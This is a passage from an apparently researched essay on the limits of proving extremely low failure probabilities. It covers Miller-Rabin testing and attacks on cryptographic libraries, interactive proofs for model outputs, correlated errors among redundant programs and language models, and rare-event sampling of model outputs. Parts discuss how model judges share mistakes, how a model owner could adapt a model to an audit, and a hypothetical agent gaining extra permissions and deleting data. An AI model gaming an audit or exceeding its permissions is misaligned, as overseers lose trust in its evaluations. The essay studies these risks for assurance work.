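Self-correction also makes it irrelevant which inputs come up in real use. A user might care only about one strange string that testing would never have produced, but the program still receives uniformly random strings, as it did during testing. This works only if the program computes a fixed function, so that its answer to one string doesn't depend on earlier inputs. The function must also be *random self-reducible*, meaning that answers on random inputs determine the answer on a chosen one. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld gave similar methods for a few other functions, including integer multiplication.

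### What the error probability refers to

All the randomness in these tests comes from the tester. The number 91 is composite whoever supplies it and however often such numbers occur. The bound of 4^-167 is an average over the tester's choice of bases, so it holds for every composite, including one picked by an enemy who knows exactly how the test works but can't predict the bases. The respondent's worry in 2013 about matching the real-world distribution to a hundred decimal places doesn't arise. (These bounds do leave out errors in the computer itself, which are much more likely than 10^-100.)

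The bound applies to the probability that a composite number passes the test. To calculate the probability that a number that passed is composite, the tester also needs a prior probability that the number is composite.

A random odd number of 1,024 bits has about a 1 in 355 chance of being prime, so there are about 354 composites for every prime. Suppose each composite passes a round with the maximum probability of 1/4. After one round, the numbers that passed still include about 88 composites for every prime, so the probability that one of them is composite is almost 99%. After ten rounds, that probability is about 1 in 3,000. After 167 rounds, it is about 10^-98, roughly 350 times the probability that a given composite passes all 167 rounds. It falls below 10^-100 after 171 rounds.

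The prior matters much less here than in black-box testing, where a tester who ran a million tests had to start out putting the probability of imperfection at about 10^-88 or less. Each Miller-Rabin round that a number passes divides the odds that it is composite by at least four. Even someone who starts with odds of 10^60 to 1 against the number being prime needs only 100 extra rounds to make up for them. But if an attacker sends only composites, every number that passes is composite, however many rounds it went through, and the tester can rely only on how rarely a composite passes.

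### When the bases are predictable or too few

Programmers have confused these two probabilities in real software. Most large composites are much easier to detect than the worst case, so a program that generates its own random candidates needs only a few rounds. If a random 1,024-bit candidate passes three rounds, the chance that it is composite is below 2^-80, or about 10^-24. This bound doesn't apply to numbers that someone else has chosen.

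*Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) describes attacks on the primality tests in widely used cryptographic libraries. OpenSSL, the most popular, ran only two rounds by default on numbers of 1,300 bits or more, and its documentation gave an error rate below 2^-80. The attack used composites of the form (2x + 1)(4x + 1), where x is odd and both factors are prime. For example, x = 3 gives 91. Almost exactly a quarter of the bases let a large number of this kind pass, so a 2,048-bit example passed both rounds with probability 1/16.

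Other libraries used enough rounds but chose the bases badly.

| Library | How it chose the bases | Size of the composite | How often the composite passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | At random, but only two | 2,048 bits | 1 time in 16 |
| GMP | With a random number generator that always started in the same state | 1,024 bits | Always, up to 15 rounds |
| Mini-GMP | From the formula x² + x + 41 for x = 0, 1, 2 and so on | 2,960 bits | Always, up to 101 rounds |
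| JSBN | At random from the primes below 1,000 | 4,279 bits | Always |
| Cryptlib | In order from a list of primes, 100 at most | 2,329 bits | Always |
| LibTomMath | In order from the first 256 primes | 7,023 bits | Always |

GMP's bases looked random, but they depended only on the number under test. An attacker could therefore try composites in private until one passed with its own 15 bases. With truly random bases, a composite would have at most about a one in a billion chance of passing 15 rounds, and each new test could expose it. The composite that Albrecht and colleagues found passes every time. A simple search would have taken about 2^47 trials, but they shortened it by considering only composites of a special form, and used 33,885 hours of processor time.

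JSBN picked its bases at random each time, but from only 168 primes. The Monier-Rabin theorem limits the share of all bases from 1 to n − 1 that let a composite n pass. A composite can pass with all 168 of those primes without violating that limit, and more rounds would then not detect it.

Such composites can help an attacker break a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which two parties use a public prime number to agree on a secret key. An attacker who can replace the prime with a suitable composite can work out the key. Albrecht and colleagues showed that parameter checks in two other libraries, Bouncy Castle and Botan, would accept such malicious values. Sedlacek, Jancar and Svenda later tried specially built composites on smartcards in *Fooling primality tests on smartcards* (2020).

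Several of the libraries made changes. WolfSSL, which had copied its test from LibTomMath, switched to pseudorandom bases. GMP and Cryptlib left their tests unchanged, and OpenSSL's default stayed weak against numbers chosen to fool it. Albrecht and colleagues recommended the Baillie-PSW test, which combines one Miller-Rabin round with a different kind of test. No composite below 2^64 passes it, and nobody has found a larger one that does. But there is no proof that none exists, and the mathematician Carl Pomerance has given an informal argument that there are infinitely many. Users of Baillie-PSW therefore rely on a long search that has found no counterexample, whereas Miller-Rabin with properly random bases has a proven error bound. Massimo and Paterson, in *A Performant, Misuse-Resistant API for Primality Testing*, tried to prevent misuse by designing a test that takes the number as its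 only input and comes with a guarantee for every number.

### Why most programs have no detection lemma

The proofs for 91 and for matrices both pair each check that misses a fault with a check that catches it. This is possible because arithmetic connects the results of different checks. For example, because base 2 exposes 91, multiplication gives a family of other bases that must expose it too.

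An ordinary program's results on different inputs need not be related. A line added to any working program can make it fail on one particular 42-byte input. The program is then faulty, but random 42-byte inputs would expose the fault only about once in 10^101 tries. A detection lemma for programs in general is therefore false. It would be true if a program counted as faulty only when it failed on at least half of its inputs, but then a program that failed on 49% of them would count as sound.

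The same applies to the generic optimization problems in the 2013 exchange. To establish a detection lemma, someone would have to prove that any candidate capable of causing a disaster does so on a fixed share of the tests. For the code that represents a system's goals, nobody knows an equation that relates its behavior on different inputs the way linearity does.

A statistical method can sometimes exploit the same structure as a proof. The *PCP theorem*, a 1990s result about probabilistically checkable proofs, shows how to rewrite any formal proof in a somewhat longer form that can be checked by reading only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. If a statement is false, the check rejects any supposed proof of it at least half the time, because the rewriting spreads a single mistake across the whole text. The probability that 333 independent checks all accept such a proof is therefore below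 10^-100. However, somebody still has to state the claim formally and find a proof to rewrite.

### Models that prove their answers

Researchers have tried to give machine learning systems this kind of structure by having a model prove each answer. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (also released in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) defined a *self-proving model*, which gives an answer and then responds to questions from a *verifier*, a simple program that accepts or rejects the answer. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. This *soundness* guarantee holds for every input and against any model, even one with unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code. But the model must not be able to predict the verifier's random questions,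 just as an attacker must not be able to predict the bases in Miller-Rabin.

Amit and colleagues tried this with the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof is a pair of whole numbers. For example, the greatest common divisor of 91 and 35 is 7, and a proof is the pair 2 and −5, because 2 × 91 − 5 × 35 = 7. The verifier checks that 7 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 91 and 35 divides the left side of the equation, so it also divides 7 and can't be larger than 7. The verifier doesn't need randomness, and s is zero.

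A small language model trained only on answers got 99.8% right but gave no proofs. A model trained on examples with proofs gave an acceptable proof for 60.3% of the test pairs. Further training that rewarded accepted proofs raised this to 78.3%. The best model, whose training examples also included intermediate steps of the calculation, proved 96% of its answers.

The 96% is an ordinary test result from 1,000 pairs of numbers, and it could fall if the model received different kinds of pairs. The guarantee against accepting a wrong answer would stay the same. When the proof fails, the user knows not to rely on the answer and can try again. This helps when having no answer is safe, but it helps less when a system has to act at once, like the flight-control programs that Butler and Finelli considered.

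The main limitation is that each task needs its own verifier. Each model in the study learned only one task. In principle, interactive proofs exist for a huge range of formally defined problems, but no one has a formal definition of "this modification will not cause a catastrophe" from which to write a verifier.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier too, which could extend the method to tasks for which nobody can write a verifier by hand. But no theorem then limits how often the verifier accepts a wrong answer, so its error rate must also be measured by testing.

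*Trust but Verify* (2026) used an existing language model as the verifier in a dialogue of several rounds. If the verifier misses a false claim with probability at most q in each round, whatever happened in earlier rounds, it misses the claim in all T rounds with probability at most q^T. This bound has the form of a detection lemma, but q is an assumption about the verifier's competence. The assumption failed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The answers the verifier accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected, and more rounds can't help a verifier that lacks the knowledge to spot the error.

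A similar difficulty arises when the verifier is a person. Zhang and Sedoc's 2025 version assumed an idealized human verifier and independent rounds. Its successor, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), allows for verifiers who make mistakes and gives bounds that don't require independent rounds. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) stays closer to the classical theory. It proposes *doubly-efficient* interactive proofs, in which producing the proof is also computationally feasible, as an alternative to having two models argue before a judge.

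Some systems give a mathematical guarantee about a large language model's output, but only about how it was computed. *Sable* (2026) is a method for proving that an output is exactly what a model with particular weights computes from an input. It turns the computation into polynomials and checks them at random points, so a false claim survives a step only if the random point happens to be a root. The probability of accepting a false claim is at most 2^-103.4, or about 10^-31, per attempt. A cheater can make many attempts by trying different inputs to the hash function that supplies the random points, and a trillion attempts raise the bound to about 10^-19. The proof also assumes that this hash function behaves like a truly random one. Even if all of this holds, a harmful answer passes the check if the model really produced it.

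Such proofs take a lot of computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a kind that needs less and tolerates outputs that are only approximately correct. Its guarantee is relative to stated distributions of models and queries, so unlike the other proofs, it does not hold for every input.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies the question closest to the one from 2013, which is whether an auditor can verify a model's failure rate with fewer evaluations if the model's owner, whom the auditor doesn't trust, helps. Without help, estimating a failure rate to within g generally takes about 1/g² evaluations of the model. In the paper's protocol, the owner runs about 1/g² evaluations and the auditor repeats only about 1/g. If the audit uses generated inputs, a public random value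 such as a lottery draw can determine them, but it must be drawn after the owner has fixed the model. Otherwise the owner could adapt the model to the audit, much as an attacker could search for a composite that fits GMP's bases.

Couteau and colleagues also proved that the auditor needs at least about 1/g evaluations, however much the owner helps. To certify a failure rate to within 10^-100, the auditor would still have to evaluate the model about 10^100 times.

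## Multiplying small probabilities

Another way to reach a tiny failure probability is to show that a failure requires several unlikely events at once. If the events are independent, their probabilities multiply, and each may be large enough to measure.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, gave an example in *Competing with sampling*. A detector labels each of an AI model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Suppose researchers study the detector's internals and find that it reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. They also find that the conditions are independent for these inputs, and that each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^-6 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-18. Estimating it directly would take about 10^18 samples, but measuring the three conditions separately takes only about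 3 million.

Testing more conditions takes few extra runs, because the same runs can test all of them. If none of seventeen independent conditions held in about 6 million runs, we could conclude with 95% confidence that each has a probability below 10^-6, and therefore that their product is below 10^-102.

If the conditions aren't independent, we can't multiply their probabilities. The probability that they all hold still can't exceed the probability of any one of them, so the lowest upper bound we can guarantee is 10^-6. If the conditions always hold together, for instance because the same strange kind of input triggers all of them, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^-6 whether there are three conditions or seventeen.

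Testing can't replace the missing assumption. For any three events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

A tester can measure the second factor only on inputs for which A holds, and these turn up once in a million runs. Showing that the factor is below 10^-6 takes 3 million such inputs, or 3 × 10^12 runs. The third factor takes 3 million inputs for which both A and B hold, or 3 × 10^18 runs. Bounding the probability of a catastrophe directly would take the same number, so measuring the factors separately saves runs only if the events are independent.

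In ARC's example, the evidence that the three conditions are independent comes from understanding the structure of the model, the detector and the input distribution. ARC acknowledged that the example is simplistic and that real networks will have far more complicated structure. In the Miller-Rabin test, the tester makes the rounds independent by drawing a new random base for each one. A tester cannot make the three conditions independent this way, because their independence depends on how the model works and what inputs it receives.

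### Common causes

Suppose two safeguards each fail with probability 10^-50 under normal conditions, and these failures are independent. The probability that both fail is then 10^-100. Now suppose that an event with probability 10^-9, such as an intruder gaining control of the whole system, disables both. The total probability of failure is

10^-9 + (1 − 10^-9) × 10^-100,

which differs from 10^-9 only in the 100th decimal place.

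A third safeguard would reduce the product to 10^-150, but if the same event disables it too, the total stays at 10^-9. To claim 10^-100, engineers would have to show that all common causes together have a probability below 10^-100, which is no easier than the original problem. Even the 10^-50 for each safeguard holds only under normal conditions, because the common cause alone makes each one fail with probability at least 10^-9.

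Common causes also affect mechanical systems. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

### Surviving wrong instructions

The respondent's own route to 10^-100 in 2013 combined rarely failing transistors with a proof that the program survives any one wrong instruction.

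Suppose a processor gets each instruction wrong with probability q, and the errors are independent. A program that runs N instructions and survives any single error can fail only if at least two instructions go wrong. There are about N²/2 pairs of instructions, and both members of a given pair go wrong with probability q², so the program fails with probability at most about N²q²/2.

An engineer can use testing to put an upper bound on q. A processor that runs 3 billion instructions a second completes 3 × 10^15 of them in about twelve days. If the engineer can check the results and finds no errors, q is below 10^-15 with 95% confidence. For a self-modification that takes a billion instructions, the chance of at least one error is then at most 10^-6, and the chance of two or more is at most 5 × 10^-13. The proof has made the program millions of times safer, but this last bound is still almost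 88 orders of magnitude above 10^-100.

A proof that the program survives more wrong instructions could bring the bound below 10^-100. If failure takes at least m wrong instructions, its probability is at most (Nq)^m/m!. With Nq = 10^-6, this falls below 10^-100 when m is 15, so the proof would have to show that the program survives any 14 wrong instructions. If the proof covers only one wrong instruction, q has to be at most about 10^-59, which no feasible test could show.

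In this argument, the engineer measures q and proves that the program survives a certain number of errors, but assumes that the errors are independent and that those covered by the proof match those that real hardware makes. Overheating could spoil thousands of instructions at once, and a flaw in the processor's design could spoil the same kind of instruction every time.

Butler and Finelli thought it reasonable to assume that the physical failures of separate computers are independent, provided that each computer has its own housing and power supply, is electrically isolated from the others, and has enough shielding. They added that the assumption is "not provable or testable".

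Separate computers don't protect against bugs, because three copies of a program all fail on the same inputs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that redundancy can make hardware much more reliable when its parts wear out independently, but that it doesn't immediately follow that software gets the same advantage.

### Programs written separately

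*N-version programming* is meant to give software this advantage. Several teams each write their own version of a program from the same specification, without consulting each other. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer.

Suppose there are three versions, each with a failure probability of 10^-6. The majority can be wrong only if at least two versions fail on the same input. Butler and Finelli calculated that this has a probability of about 3 × 10^-12 if the versions fail independently. Without independence it could be as high as 1.5 × 10^-6, slightly worse than using one version alone. (It can't be higher, because every failed vote uses up at least two individual failures.)

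By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of separately written programs. Knight and Leveson cited the Airbus A310's slat and flap controls, which disconnect if the two programs disagree, and railway signals around Gothenburg, which turn red if their programs disagree.

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The experimenters gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The experimenters then ran the programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

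Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But different programs often failed on the same inputs.

| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs expected if failures were independent | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | About 127 | 1,255 |
| Three or more | About 0.5 | 704 |

The expected numbers follow from the failure rates of the individual programs. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

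Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One program from the University of Virginia failed 2,297 times, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed 936 times. With independent failures, both would have failed on about two of the same inputs, but they did so on 325.

Some of the shared mistakes were mathematical. To check whether three points lie on a line, a program can calculate the angle they form at one of the points. The points are on a line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, since they used different algorithms. The first program failed every time the second did.

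About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people get them wrong in the same way. When they asked the students which parts were most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. Another possibility was that ordinary testing removes faults found in only one program more easily than shared ones. If so, testing each version thoroughly could leave behind the faults that voting can't correct.

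Knight and Leveson avoided generalizing too far from a single problem. They concluded that N-version programming might still be useful, but that calculations that assume independence could overstate its reliability. Some proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it. According to Butler and Finelli, experiments by other researchers confirmed the original conclusion.

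### Why experiments cannot confirm independence

Knight and Leveson could detect the dependence between their programs because the programs failed together often enough to observe. Butler and Finelli pointed out that this would not work for highly reliable software.

In one of their examples, each of three versions fails with probability 10^-5 per hour. If the versions are independent, at least two of them fail together with probability 3 × 10^-10 per hour. If the real probability is 10^-7 per hour, a century of testing, or about 876,000 hours, would have only about an 8% chance of revealing even one joint failure. After seeing none, the testers might well conclude that the versions are independent and report a probability more than 300 times too low.

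A model that allows for some dependence has the same difficulty. Two wrong versions out of three are enough to lose the vote, so the probability that any two versions fail together can't exceed the probability that the whole system fails. If the system's failure probability is to be below 10^-9, each pair's joint failure probability must be below 10^-9 too. Someone has to establish this directly or derive it with a formula from quantities that are easier to measure. But an experiment could check such a formula only for software that fails fairly often, and it might not hold for software that hardly ever fails.

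An experiment can therefore refute independence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but can't confirm it at the probabilities that matter. The problem gets worse as the claimed probability gets smaller. If two safeguards are each claimed to fail with probability 10^-50, a common cause with probability 10^-30 would make the chance of both failing 10^70 times higher than the product, and no experiment would reveal that cause.

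### Errors that language models share

Someone seeking several independent opinions can now ask several language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how similar the models' mistakes are, using 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and 349 models' answers to about 12,000 questions on another.

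When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to agree more, but so did accurate models from different companies, which suggests that mistakes don't become more independent as models improve.

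Correlated errors also weaken a common safeguard, in which one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used some models as judges, which marked another model's answer right if it matched their own and wrong if it didn't. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they accepted a wrong answer whenever they had made the same mistake. If a model and its checker are each wrong 1% of the time, multiplying gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are wrong. But if the checker shares half of the model's mistakes, the chance is 1 in 200.

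*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight-Leveson experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those then made no mistakes on a million inputs. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

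Most of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are almost in a line, the circle through them is enormous. The mistake appeared in programs in all three languages and from several coding tools.

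Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, but 10,296 of those contained at least two flawless programs, which would outvote the third whenever it failed. The other 5,452 groups failed on 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419. If three programs each failed independently on 419 inputs in a million, the group would fail only about once in two million inputs.

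Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern in 224 programming problems. They used twelve models, many of them small or outdated. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if failures were independent, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30%. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

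Failures were also more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. The failures left in a well-tested system probably come disproportionately from such inputs, so correlations measured on ordinary inputs may be too low.

### Voting on every step

Voting can be very effective when most mistakes are random. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

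At each step, the system gave a small language model the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The model got roughly one step in 1,000 wrong. At that rate, its chance of completing the puzzle without voting would have been about 10^-456.

The system asked for answers to each step until one was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that only one wrong answer competes with the right one, and that each vote is wrong with probability q. Swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence where the wrong answer wins gives a sequence where the right answer wins. The original sequence has k more wrong votes than right ones, and the new sequence has the reverse, so the original is (q/(1 − q))^k times as likely as the new one. This is true of every such sequence, so the odds of the wrong answer winning are (q/(1 − q))^k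 to 1.

Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3. With q = 1/1,000, the probability of a wrong decision is then about 10^-9 per step, or 0.1% over the whole puzzle. The system completed the puzzle without an error. With k = 34, the same formula gives 10^-102 per step, and each decision takes only about 34 votes.

This calculation assumes that every step has the same error rate. Meyerson and colleagues stated this assumption and considered it reasonable because the steps were so similar. The votes on any one step are like tosses of the same coin, since each is a new random answer from the same model to nearly always the same prompt. But the chance of error may differ from step to step. An average error rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean that the model has a 0.1% chance of error on every step, or that it always gets the same 0.1% of steps wrong, in which case voting would not help.

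In a preliminary check, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. This is only weak evidence that errors don't repeat, because by the rule of three, the rate of double errors could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. The average error rate was 1 in 1,000, so up to 30% of the model's errors could have been repeatable.

If every step in the full run had the same error rate, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two steps. With lenient rules about which answers to accept, both were wrong much more often. Discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which were often signs of confused reasoning, reduced the number of these steps.

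Even then, one step took 18 votes to decide. One peg held a stack with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 at the top, and in some answers the model treated disk 14 as the top disk. The right move eventually won, but the model was clearly much more likely to make a mistake on this step than on most others.

If the wrong answer is more likely than the right one, voting makes an error more likely. Suppose that on some step the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. With k = 34, the right answer wins the vote on that step only about one time in a million. Meyerson and colleagues suggested rewording the prompt or using different models to make errors less correlated, but the results of Kim, Ron and Nogueira suggest that using different models would only partly solve the problem. If one step in a billion remains like this, the probability of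 an error on a randomly chosen step stays near 10^-9, however large k is.

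## Estimating rare failures by biased sampling and extrapolation

A tester who knows how likely every input is can use *importance sampling*, which means drawing the dangerous inputs far more often than they really occur and correcting for this afterwards. The tester weights each failure by the input's real probability divided by the probability of drawing it in the test, so a failure on an input drawn a million times too often counts as a millionth of a failure. The sum of these weighted failures, divided by the number of samples, estimates the failure probability.

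### Estimating 10^-100 from 10,000 samples

Suppose a system receives one number from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and fails whenever the number exceeds a = 21.27. The failure probability is about 10^-100. A computer can calculate this from a formula, so we can check estimates against it. To estimate the probability to within 5% by plain sampling, a tester would need about 400 failures, which would take about 4 × 10^102 draws.

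Now suppose the tester draws 10,000 numbers from a normal distribution centered at 21.27 instead. About half of them exceed the threshold. Each number x gets the weight e^(a²/2 − ax), the ratio of the heights of the two bell curves at x. This weight is about 6 × 10^-99 at the threshold and 1.7 billion times smaller at 22.27, so only the few hundred draws just above the threshold affect the estimate much. The estimate is 10^-100, with a standard error of about 5%.

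As with the coins in the 2013 exchange, the probability can easily be lowered from 10^-100 to 10^-400, here by moving the threshold to 42.81. Estimating it to the same accuracy takes only about twice as many samples.

The proof about black-box testing doesn't rule this out, because this tester knows the distribution of the inputs and where the failures are.

### Failures that the sampler never visits

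Suppose the system also fails on numbers below −10, without the tester knowing. A standard normal variable falls below −10 with probability 8 × 10^-24, so these failures make up almost all of the failure probability. But −10 is more than 31 standard deviations from the center of the biased sampler, so the chance that any of the 10,000 draws falls below −10 is less than 10^-210. The tester will get the same estimate as before, 10^-100 with a standard error of 5%, which will be too low by a factor of nearly 10^77.

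Importance sampling is *unbiased*, meaning that its estimates would average out to the true value over infinitely many repetitions. This holds in the example because about once in 10^210 repetitions, a draw would land below −10 and receive a weight of more than 10^190, which would make up for all the underestimates. But nobody will ever see such a repetition, and the standard error doesn't reveal the problem because it depends on how much the observed weights vary.

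A tester who suspects a problem at −10 can easily address it by centering half of the draws there. Importance sampling therefore gives a good estimate of the failures that the tester knows how to reach, but a guarantee also requires an argument that no other failures exist.

If n samples from a biased sampler produce no failures, then by the rule of three the sampler's own failure probability is below 3/n with 95% confidence. If no failing input has a weight above W, the real failure probability is then below 3W/n. Weights average 1 over the biased sampler's inputs, so some inputs must have a weight of at least 1. A tester who can't rule out failures on those inputs has to use a W of at least 1, which gives a bound no better than plain testing. To get a bound of 10^-100 from a million samples, the tester must prove that every failing input has a weight below about 3 × 10^-95.

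### Biased samplers for language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks each token at random according to probabilities it calculates. Researchers can use these probabilities to apply importance sampling to the model's outputs. They can also apply it to the inputs if they specify an input distribution.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods at ARC on three small models with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of Spanish words. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as its top choice for the next token. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs of each kind. They then chose tokens with probabilities between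 10^-9 and 10^-5, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

One of the two samplers used the model's gradients to find input tokens that favor the target and drew those more often. The other took a random walk through the inputs, changing one token at a time and favoring inputs that gave the target a high score. It could find tokens that favor the target only in combination, and it did best on the largest model. Its typical error there was a factor of about 5, compared with a factor of 14 for guessing the same probability for every target.

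The methods often returned an estimate of zero, so to get even this modest result, Wu and Hilton adjusted the outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) objected in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those true probabilities in practice.

For outputs, a natural biased sampler is a less safe version of the same model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt. They made the unsafe versions by activation steering, which changes the numbers passed between the model's layers as it runs. They then sampled answers from an unsafe version and reweighted them. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 10^-4, and their estimates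 matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Long outputs make the weights unstable. The weight of a whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences build up. If the original model gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability 1% higher than the unsafe version does, the answer has a weight of 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, and can dominate the estimate by itself.

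Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tried to control this by training the sampler. They adjusted a copy of the model until it produced the rare event often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, this doesn't require starting with examples of the event, which can be hard to get for rare events. Yang and colleagues tested it on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10^-9, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events below 10^-7, the smaller model needed only 128 samples per estimate after training. In 95% of repeated runs, the estimate was on average within 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 16) of the truth.

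The training uses a *surrogate*, a score that determines how the copy changes. If the event is that an AI agent gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive delete command, the surrogate could be the probability of the delete command alone. This surrogate is too broad because it also rewards attempts without the permissions. Yang and colleagues found this tolerable, since it mostly wastes samples. A surrogate that is too narrow does more harm because training then moves the copy away from some of the real failures. Those failures become even less likely to be sampled, so the weights that would have exposed the problem never appear in the data. The same problem arose with the failure region below −10, but nobody can draw the failure regions of a language model.

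### A much rarer estimate

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) report the smallest probability in this line of work. They studied how often a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories would produce text that is very hard to read. They measured difficulty with the automated readability index, a formula based on average word and sentence length.

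Their sampler starts with one completed story, cuts it at a random point, and has the model write a new ending. It always keeps the new version if it is harder to read, but keeps an easier version only sometimes, and less often the stronger the bias. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a collection of unusually difficult stories. Dorman and colleagues ran the sampler at several strengths of bias and combined the results to reconstruct the original model's distribution. In a talk, Dorman reported estimates as low as 10^-14 from about a million samples, a 10^8-fold improvement over plain sampling.

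The lowest estimates warrant caution. When Dorman and colleagues compared their results with those from half as many steps, some estimates for the rarest texts changed by nearly their full size. They concluded that these were probably still of the right order of magnitude. When strongly biased, the sampler also tended to get stuck on highly repetitive text. One story about a rhinoceros turned into the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times, which the formula counts as one extremely long word.

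The comparison by plain sampling used 4.2 million stories, so it couldn't check probabilities much below 10^-6. Yang and colleagues pointed out that the distribution below that is unverified. When they tried the method on events of known probability, it found none rarer than about 10^-5. Even if the estimate of 10^-14 is correct, it is 86 orders of magnitude above 10^-100.

### Multilevel splitting

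*Multilevel splitting* reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones. The tester chooses a score s that measures how close an input is to failure, and a series of rising levels L₁, L₂, …, L_K, the last of which means failure. Since an input can't reach a level without passing the ones below it,

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K given s ≥ L_(K−1)).

For the normal variable, the score can be the number itself. Half of all draws exceed 0, half of those exceed 0.67, and half of those exceed 1.15. After 332 halvings, the level is about 21.27. With 10,000 independent samples at each level, or 3.3 million in total, the standard error would be about 18% of the final estimate.

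This formula has the same form as the one for ARC's three conditions, where the tester had to wait for inputs that happened to meet the first two. Splitting avoids that wait by keeping the inputs that reached a level, copying them, and changing the copies at random to get new inputs above the same level. The random changes have to preserve the relative probabilities of these inputs, so the tester still needs to know the input distribution. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026), which applies splitting to a different problem, credits the method to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris.

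Whether the sampler finds the failures below −10 depends on the score. If the score is x, the first level discards all the negative numbers, and the sampler misses these failures just as importance sampling did. If the score is the distance from zero, about half of the samples that score above 10 are below −10, and the tester discovers the second region. Before running the sampler, though, the tester has no particular reason to prefer the second score.

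Some failures have no useful score. If a program fails on one particular 42-byte input and works on every other, nothing distinguishes an input that is close to failure from one that isn't. Yang and colleagues gave a more realistic example, an agent that either deletes important data or doesn't. The ideal score for a partly finished run is the probability that it will end in failure. But before the run begins, that score is the failure probability we want to estimate, so calculating it would already solve the problem.

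Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem, with probabilities from 10^-9 to 10^-5. They changed the numbers in the model's final layer instead of the input text, because those numbers vary smoothly and are easier to move toward a target. This required fitting a distribution to the numbers, and the accuracy of the estimates is limited by how well that distribution fits.

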